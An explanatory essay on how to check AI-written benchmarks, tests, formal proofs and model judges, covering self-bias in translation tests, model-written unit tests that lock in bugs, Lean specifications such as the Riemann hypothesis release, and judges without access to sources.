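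For false answers that a model writes freely, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one among n random items is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. The formula assumes that the reader recognises a faulty item on sight, which is reasonable for a sentence that stops halfway but not for an outdated drug dose, which looks normal.

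### Tests that suit their author

A test can favour the model that wrote it even when it has no answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this in translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training text: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English. The model that wrote each text then scored its translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the scores into ranks.

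Their measure of self-bias differs from the one in SILENCER. Let r(i, j) be the average rank of model i on the test that model j wrote and judged, with 1 as the best rank. Then

bias(i) = r(i, i) − the average of r(i, j) over the other models j.

A negative number means that a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. These are the average ranks over the four languages:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
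|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model comes first on its own test. Claude comes last on the other two tests, so its bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. If one of the three models is the best translator from these languages, at least two of the tests rank the wrong model first.

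To separate the causes, the researchers also had each model write the texts while MetricX-QE, a separate translation-scoring model, judged the translations. In another test, each model judged translations of texts from a human-written collection.

| Self-bias | Writes only | Judges only | Writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
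| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |

For all three models, writing and judging together produced significantly more bias than writing alone, so Xu and colleagues describe the two sources of bias as compounding. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the measured bias was larger for judging alone than for both jobs together, though the comparison is loose because the texts were different. Only Claude's results clearly show more bias from the two jobs together than from either one.

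Writing a text helps a model translate it partly because the models also wrote a reference translation for each text, which encouraged them to avoid sentences they could not translate well. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, the error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49. But the self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts, so the reference translations cannot be the whole explanation.

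Xu and colleagues think the main reason is that a model with a poor command of a language uses a narrow set of phrases. It may then translate those phrases better than other models do, and recognise them when it judges. Although the researchers had prescribed varied topics, styles and lengths, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, a phrase repeated at least ten times. One Aymara text about mobile phones kept repeating a single word, which Gemini's own translation replaced with "various other activities". But about 90% of Gemini's translations of its own repetitive Aymara texts kept the repetition, compared with 94% of other models' translations.

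Repetition does not explain the ranking of the three models. Claude's texts were the most varied and had no such repetition, yet it had the largest bias when it did both the writing and the judging. Its bias from writing alone was the smallest, which suggests that most of the combined bias came from its judging.

Using more varied texts reduces the bias but doesn't remove the part that comes from the judge. The researchers compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. With MetricX-QE as judge, the bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also judged, Claude's bias fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

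The bias also depends on the language of the texts. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, every self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. With open-ended chatbot questions in English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1 had a self-bias of about −0.2 in both languages, close to its −0.218 in Bemba, so command of the language cannot be the only cause.

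The formula compares each model with its peers, so it cannot reveal a bias that all three share. If all of them misread the same Bemba idiom and give the misreading full marks, their ranks do not change. The peers' own biases also affect the result. If GPT-4.1 unfairly ranks itself first on its own test, it lowers Gemini's rank there, and a fair Gemini will then seem to overrate itself. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would provide a more reliable basis for comparison. MetricX-QE is independent of the three models, which makes the results for writing alone more convincing, but it is also a trained model.

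Self-bias matters less when the models being compared differ greatly in quality. All three models ranked the open-weight models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order on Bemba, though GPT-4.1 was biased in its ranking of Qwen3. A developer can reasonably use a test written by a strong model to compare much weaker ones, but using it to choose between the model that wrote it and a close rival is a bad idea.

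### Valid questions that are easier

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, while people checked the questions and supplied the answers. DROP requires reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA requires reasoning about negation. In one CondaQA item, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version of the passage, the guitar is among the things that burned, which reverses the answer.

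The instructions for human writers produced poor results when given to the model, so the researchers wrote new prompts, had the model produce eight questions for each passage and used further model calls to filter them. The final DROP prompt scored 100% on a trial sample of 16. On larger samples, one of the researchers judged about 89% of the DROP questions and 73% of the CondaQA questions to be valid.

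Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared the model's work with the originals. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions as valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. The difference on DROP was in the same direction but smaller. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model followed the guidelines more literally than people, who took more liberties.

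The generated questions were much easier, however. On DROP, the scores of five models rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, but their order stayed the same, so the easier test could still rank them. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last on the original questions to first on the generated ones. Llama 3.3 went from first to last on the strictest CondaQA measure, which counts a set of related passages as correct only if a model gets every answer right. The percentages imply only 43 sets in one version and 44 in the other, so the exact order is uncertain.

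In this comparison, people supplied the answers to the generated questions, and a question counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed. GPT-4 Turbo did not gain more than the other models on the questions it had written. Its score on CondaQA rose by 3 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 14. This fits the finding in SILENCER that wrong answer keys cause most of the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. The comparison also shows that correct keys and careful checking do not make a test hard enough.

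### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Models can also converge on one kind of test. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench* describes an informal experiment, separate from the study by Zheng, Luo and colleagues. Several leading models received a report on existing benchmarks and had to invent a new, solvable one that other frontier models would fail. They could try again after seeing their failures. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, while the others mostly wrote tasks that were too easy or had no solution.

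The models tended to write tests of what the post calls "bureaucratic forensics". In GPT-5.2's winning test, the solver must work out the reimbursable total, in cents, from bundles of travel expenses that include cancelled receipts and duplicates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tests were more varied and included tasks about moving through space, but they were brittle. The post links the preference for paperwork to AI companies' interest in messy office work. The models may also have favoured paperwork because they all started from the same report on what already existed.

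A test full of questions about expense claims doesn't measure how models perform on the tasks it leaves out, even if it is valid, difficult and fair to every model. Readers can't tell from the scores that anything is missing. Having the same models write more questions may only produce more questions about expense claims.

Asking several models for topics could help if the models miss different ones. In SILENCER, sharing topics barely changed self-bias in mathematics, from 0.121 to 0.118, but the researchers did not measure how many important topics every model had missed. Zheng, Luo and colleagues took their topics from human-made benchmarks and note that their tests have the same gaps as those benchmarks. A developer could find other gaps by comparing the topic list with users' real questions or accident reports, since neither depends on a model's choice of topics.

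### The defence of ERI

ERI has no human-checked answers, and Naser and colleagues offer four arguments against the charge that it is circular.

They argue first that the benchmark measures how models compare, so errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and do not distort the ranking. But a wrong reference answer rewards the models that share the error, as in the example of the 1,000 questions. The researchers also say that outdated design rules and building codes do not invalidate comparisons, but an outdated rule can distort a ranking just as the old donanemab dose did.

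They also point out that no single system wrote, answered and judged the questions. The judges came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and the ranking was the same with each judge. This is good evidence that OpenAI's judge did not decide the result. However, all three judges used reference answers from GPT-5 Mini, and the winner was GPT-5, another OpenAI model. Changing the judge would not remove any advantage GPT-5 got from those answers. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.48 to 4.31, a gap that two extra points on 8.5% of the questions would produce. Nothing in the study shows that GPT-5 had such an advantage, and Zheng, Luo and colleagues found that models usually gained little on tests written by their own company's models. A simple check would be to have Claude or DeepSeek write new reference answers to the same questions.

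The third argument is that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. Naser and colleagues reason that if a reference answer had been wrong, at least one of these models would have given a different answer and lost marks. This assumes that the models would not all make the same mistake, which is the point in doubt. Their high scores do make those reference answers more likely to be right, but they don't support the reference answers for the other 31.2% of questions.

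Finally, the researchers looked for questions on which the frontier models scored 3 or less, since a correct response might lose marks against a false reference answer. Only 1.7% of the questions met this condition. The researchers call this an upper bound on systematic errors in the reference answers, but the true rate could be higher. The count misses a false reference answer if the frontier models repeat its error and score well, or if the judges give a good mark to a correct response that contradicts it. Some of the questions in the 1.7% may also simply be hard. They are still useful as a list for an engineer to check first.

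Some of ERI's results hold despite these objections. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 scored 1.52 points more than Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, the errors could change that gap by at most 0.8 points. Small differences between leading models need better evidence. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the answers against engineering codes and standards.

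### Questions from documents and existing data

A model can write questions without supplying the answers from memory. Guan and colleagues built their medical questions from published guidelines, so the correct recommendations did not depend on what a model remembered. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that turns existing annotated datasets into tests for tasks that users specify. Its questions fit the tasks and distinguish between models. Where people made the original annotations, their judgements are evidence from outside the pipeline.

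The model can still make mistakes when it turns a document or a label into a question. It may misread a passage, leave out a condition or attach a correct label to a question the label no longer fits. GPT-4 Turbo was given a Wikipedia passage for every CondaQA question, and about 27% of the questions it wrote were still invalid. But such faults are much easier to find when there is a document, because anyone who can read the passage can check the question and its answer without expertise.

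A document can also help prevent some missing questions. A developer can require the model to write a question on every section of a guideline, including sections it would otherwise ignore, but the test will still leave out any problem that the guideline omits.

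## Code tests and formal proofs when a model writes the specification

Running code and checking proofs produce external evidence because the results don't depend on what any model expects. If a function returns 180 for some input, it returns 180 even when every model in the pipeline predicts 190. A proof checker, a program that goes through a mathematical proof one logical step at a time, also accepts or rejects a proof independently of the models' judgments. But running the function shows only that it returns 180. Whether 180 is right depends on the *specification*, the statement of what a program should do or what a theorem says. If a model writes the specification, an error in it can go undetected however many times the code is run.

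A *test oracle* determines the correct output for a given input, and the *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one. Crashes are easy to judge, because a program that crashes is almost certainly wrong whatever its purpose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the harder case of logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules that should govern it, usually without triggering the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. However, a model looking for a logic bug has to work out what the rules are, and it can get them wrong.

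### A discount that passes its tests

Suppose that a shop's requirement reads "Customers get 10% off the part of an order above $100." A coding model takes this to mean 10% off the whole order once it exceeds $100. It writes a function and then a test:

```python
def total(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order

def test_total():
    assert total(80) == 80
    assert total(200) == 180
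```

The test passes. It runs every line of the function and both branches of the `if`, so its *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. But a $200 order should cost $190, because the discount applies only to the second $100. The last assertion repeats the function's misreading of the discount. If a developer later corrects the function, the test will fail and make the corrected code look wrong.

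The blog drclab describes the same problem in statistical code, where a model misreads the definition of a variance estimator and then tests the code against that misreading. Wrong estimates are easy to overlook because many are plausible numbers.

Someone working from the requirement, without looking at the function, would write the test `total(200) == 190`, which fails. The choice of input also matters, because a test with an $80 order passes under either reading.

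A second way to expose the bug is to check a property that should hold for all orders, for example, that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one. With this function, a $100 order costs $100 and a $101 order costs $90.90. A program can find the problem by comparing the price at each whole-dollar amount with the price at the next, without anyone having to calculate the correct prices. However, this check would also pass a function that wrongly took 15% off the part above $100.

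A developer could also ask for a second implementation and compare the two. If the second author reads the requirement correctly, the versions return 180 and 190 for a $200 order, and somebody has to check the requirement to see which is right. The comparison misses the error if the second author makes the same mistake, because both versions then return the same result for every order.

### Programs that fail together

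In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Every version handled more than 99% of a million test inputs correctly. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed, far more than independence predicted, and on some inputs as many as eight failed. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

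A second version can still be useful, because many failures in the experiment affected only one version and a comparison would have caught them. But the experiment shows that versions written separately can contain the same errors. Models that learned from much of the same text may well share more misreadings than the students did, just as model judges share errors. All 27 versions also came from one specification, so a mistake in it could have caused the same wrong behaviour in every version.

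### Tests that lock a bug in

Models that write tests usually see the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 ways of using models to generate expected results, and 75% of them include the program under test in the prompt. The code helps a model call the function properly, but it also supplies a ready answer to what the function should return. The measure of success can also depend on the program. One experiment in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counts an assertion as correct if it runs successfully on the program under test. That is reasonable if the program is right, but with the shop's function, the rule would count `total(200) == 180` as correct and `total(200) == 190` as invalid.

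In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) summarise two earlier studies by Konstantinou and colleagues. The first found that model-written assertions tend to capture what a program does instead of what it should do, but that model-written tests had more potential to detect faults than those from EvoSuite, an older automatic test generator. The second found that generating tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

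Their own experiment followed such tests through the history of real software. They took 145 accepted changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and introduced faults through small edits to the changed code, such as swapping one comparison for another. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose when it saw both the correct and the faulty version. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then received the faulty code, the code from before the change and the difference between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and could revise it for up to six rounds, until the test passed and covered those lines.

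| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests in the first row enforce the fault, and those in the second reveal it. In one SciPy example, the edit reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model's test asserted that it should.

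The procedure favours tests that enforce the faulty behaviour, because it rewards a test for passing on the faulty code. Standard tools would have discarded even the few tests that revealed a fault, which the researchers kept on purpose. The faults are artificial, and newer models may do better. A lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that was shown the correct version and told to find the difference had already written a test exposing each fault in the sample. When models were told to cover the changed lines and were not shown the correct version, under 5% of the tests revealed the fault.

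Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still protected their faults at the end of the project history studied. The developers' own tests later exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. The study simulates a developer who accepts every generated test without reading it, so a careful reviewer should do better.

One remedy is to take the expected behaviour from something other than the code. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) mentions AugmenTest, which prompts models to infer what a function should do from documentation and developers' comments. A small experiment in *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a software company's blog post, suggests that a written requirement and plain instructions can help too. The company restored old bugs in its product and ran model-written tests on the versions with and without each bug. It told the agents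 writing the tests to follow the requirement and report any conflict with the product. No agent treated the broken behaviour as correct, even when it could read the source code.

In the same experiment, the writers worked from detailed specifications prepared by another agent for half of the test suites, and from one-line criteria for the other half. All four suites caught the easier of two bugs. Only one caught the harder bug, and its author had the source code and the one-line criteria. The harder bug affected what people saw on the screen, but the detailed specification had directed the tests to a route that included machine-readable output, which was still correct. This omission carried over into four separate sessions. However, the tests from detailed specifications also found two real bugs that nobody had planted. The main experiment covered only two requirements, too few to settle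 which method is better, but it shows how one omission in a specification can spread to every test based on it.

### What passing tests leaves out

Tests that people write also have gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents (METR, 2026). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that marks solutions by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

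That figure allows for disagreement among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. After this adjustment, the benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Better tests could have caught some of the rejected changes, which broke other code or did not fix the problem. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure.

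METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it on only 1 of 27 issues.

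### Statement, proof and checker

Mathematicians can avoid sampling inputs altogether with formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

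A formal result has a statement of what the theorem claims and a proof that derives the claim step by step. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows, so a model can write nonsense in the proof without causing harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

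The checker gives no such protection for the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

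People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a model instead writes "for any positive a, b and c, there is some n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". This is true, and the proof takes one line. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is smaller than c⁴. Lean would accept the proof, but the result has almost nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

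### The Riemann hypothesis

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

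They argue that the formal statement is correct because it was already part of Mathlib and human experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this comparison, a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem could have been mistaken for a proof of the hypothesis.

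The rest of the work was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. The checkers ran on an inert copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte.

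Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to write the proof. The evidence is the output of checking programs that other people can run, and many did. The company's connection to both the proof and the checks would be a serious objection if the evidence were Claude's opinion of the proof instead.

The checkers themselves can have bugs, so Lean users run several in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Knight and Leveson's experiment weakened that hope. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that a short spike of them turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was among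 the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Verifying a checker this way is a stronger safeguard than adding another unverified one, because it does not depend on programs failing at different times.

People still have to read the theorem's statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the results. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib. Three others come from the release itself and concern Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family that includes close relatives of zeta. In two of these, a "less than" sign excludes actual zeros at the edge of the region, and the statements would be false with "less than or equal to". Twenty lines are few enough for a number theorist to examine every symbol.

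### Statements that few people have checked

Many AI-written results lack such a short and well-tested statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with files that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, which is impressive but weaker than the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the files proved the main theorems, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it. According to the post, there is no particular reason to expect the remaining files to fail, but nobody has yet checked them all systematically.

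Some statements are too long to read quickly. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of basic building blocks for finite groups. The statement's file draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the essential definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He or she considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

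The proof is evidence against errors that make the theorem false, but not against errors that make it too weak. If the library had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. If a definition on the list let in far too many groups, the statement would be easier to prove, and the checker would accept a proof of it. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to catch that second kind of error.

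### Proofs about software

For software, the specification also has to describe the machine that runs the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails, and restated their expected results as formal properties, so Claude did not have to invent the goals. The kernel of Rocq, another proof system, then checked Claude's proofs.

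Each proof covers every input up to a set size, which testing could not do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test enters a library, for inputs under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Within those bounds, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The libraries may still have other bugs. For example, someone could prove that the shop's discount function never crashes on an ordinary price, but it would still charge $10 too little for a $200 order.

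A model can also write the formal description by reading the code, as models do with tests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. But they argue that it doesn't yet show the code is correct, since a proof covers only the formal model and the specification that somebody wrote. If Claude had formalised the discount function from its code alone, the specification could have required 10% off the whole order, and the proof would have succeeded.

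In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and separate agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A reviewer can therefore leave 99.6% of the text to the checker. The remaining 26,000 lines are still over a thousand times as long as the statements in the Riemann release, and a mistake in those lines could mean that a valid proof establishes less about Signal than it appears to.

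## One model as judge

Summaries and medical advice can't be tested by running them, as code can, or verified with a proof checker, so many developers have a model read the output and give a verdict. The reliability of that verdict depends on what the judge model learned in training and what information the pipeline gives it. Fixing a gap in one may do nothing to fix a gap in the other.

### What a judge receives and returns

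A judge receives a prompt and returns text. In a typical prompt from *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge gets a question and two answers. It is told to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, and write a short explanation that ends with a letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. Other judges mark one answer at a time. In a prompt for finance questions from *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), the judge gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must return a score between 0 and 1.

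Like any language model, the judge writes its verdict by calculating a probability for each possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. It can't look anything up unless a developer gives it tools. Working through the problem in a written explanation first can improve the verdict, but the explanation draws on the same prompt and training as the verdict.

The finance prompt also forbids outside knowledge. This keeps the judge's own factual errors out of the grading, but it makes the reference answer the only standard, even if that answer is as outdated as the old donanemab dose.

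### What the judge cannot see

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this fluent, suitably cautious reply to a judge three times without the passages, and each time the judge found no error. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

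The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, explains the failure. In words, processing cannot recover a distinction that the input lacks. Let W be the retrieved passages, Y the assistant's reply and R the judge's report. If W can affect R only through Y, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The assistant could have written the same reply to passages without prices, and it would then have been right. The argument from two worlds with the same outputs therefore applies to a single judge too.

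Judges also have knowledge from training. If we call this knowledge K, the limit becomes I(W; R) ≤ I(W; Y, K). K may be enough to answer a question about the capital of France, but it contains almost no information about which passages an assistant retrieved this morning.

This second source can also mislead. On a set of factual questions, a judge without the supporting facts wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and grade against that belief. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

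Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho gave the same judges the same items with and without the source to measure how much it helped. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 on this measure without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

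In a second test, the judges had to find errors that people had marked in assistants' answers. Their F1 scores combine the share of those errors they found with the share of their complaints that were right. Opus, the most expensive of the three judges, scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so for errors like these a developer would do better to spend the money on giving the judge the source.

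Checking an answer for internal consistency did not make up for the missing source either, because the answers were consistent even where they contradicted their sources. Adding a detector for contradictions within the answer reduced the share of marked errors that the judge found from 65% to 30%, though it also reduced false alarms.

These tests favor the argument because most of the errors in them are conflicts with a source. When the evidence of an error was entirely in the answer, seeing the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 percentage points. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The three judges did similarly badly without the document, but that doesn't prove every judge would.

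The study's theory held up less well than its comparison of judges. Kumar and colleagues borrowed the theory from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and wrote down 83 predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard set in advance, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. But they measured the large gap between judges with and without the source, and that result doesn't depend on the theory.

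A judge may not need the whole source. When given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. This reduces the amount of text the judge has to process, but it works only if the selection step finds the right sentences.

### When a system acts on the verdict

A judge that lacks the requirements can also make the work worse if a system revises its output to satisfy the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable constraints, such as a required length or format. A judge reported faults, the model that wrote the response revised it, and a program counted how many constraints the new version met. They ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic.

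| After one revision | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Reports from a judge without the requirements or facts | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Reports from a judge with them | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Reports from an exact checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The judge without the requirements led to worse compliance with the constraints than a bare instruction to revise. Its reports led the model to fix 90 constraints and break 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken under the bare instruction. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68%.

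The judge in this test saw only the response, which is an extreme handicap. In a more realistic version, it also saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The revising model had the full instructions throughout, which probably explains why just telling it to revise worked so well.

The other two tests support a weaker conclusion. On factual questions, the judge without the facts did not clearly do more harm than revision alone. On arithmetic, the bare instruction was by far the worst option because it led the model to change correct solutions. Gemini's reports on arithmetic were not useful even when it saw the problem, but Claude Haiku 4.5's reports improved the results on all three tests as long as it had the requirements or facts.

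### Questions the judge cannot answer

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge that marks a solution wrongly is usually limited by what it knows or can work out. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured this limit with 1,200 responses to 200 questions, most about business and finance and the rest about mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts marked each response as correct or incorrect. The judge models also answered the questions, so the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on those it had got wrong.

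They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair containing one correct and one incorrect response.

| Judge and reference answer | All questions | Judge's own answer was right | Judge's own answer was wrong |
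|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, human-written reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reference | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, its own answer | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, human-written reference | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Letting GPT-4o use its own answer as the reference raised its overall agreement from 0.47 to 0.64, but all of the gain came from questions it could already answer. On the others, agreement was close to chance.

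The quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. When marking single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human-written references, ahead of GPT-4o with no reference (0.48) or with its own answers as references (0.52). When comparing pairs of responses, Qwen with human-written references scored 0.56, which was better than GPT-4o with no reference but not better than GPT-4o with its own answers.

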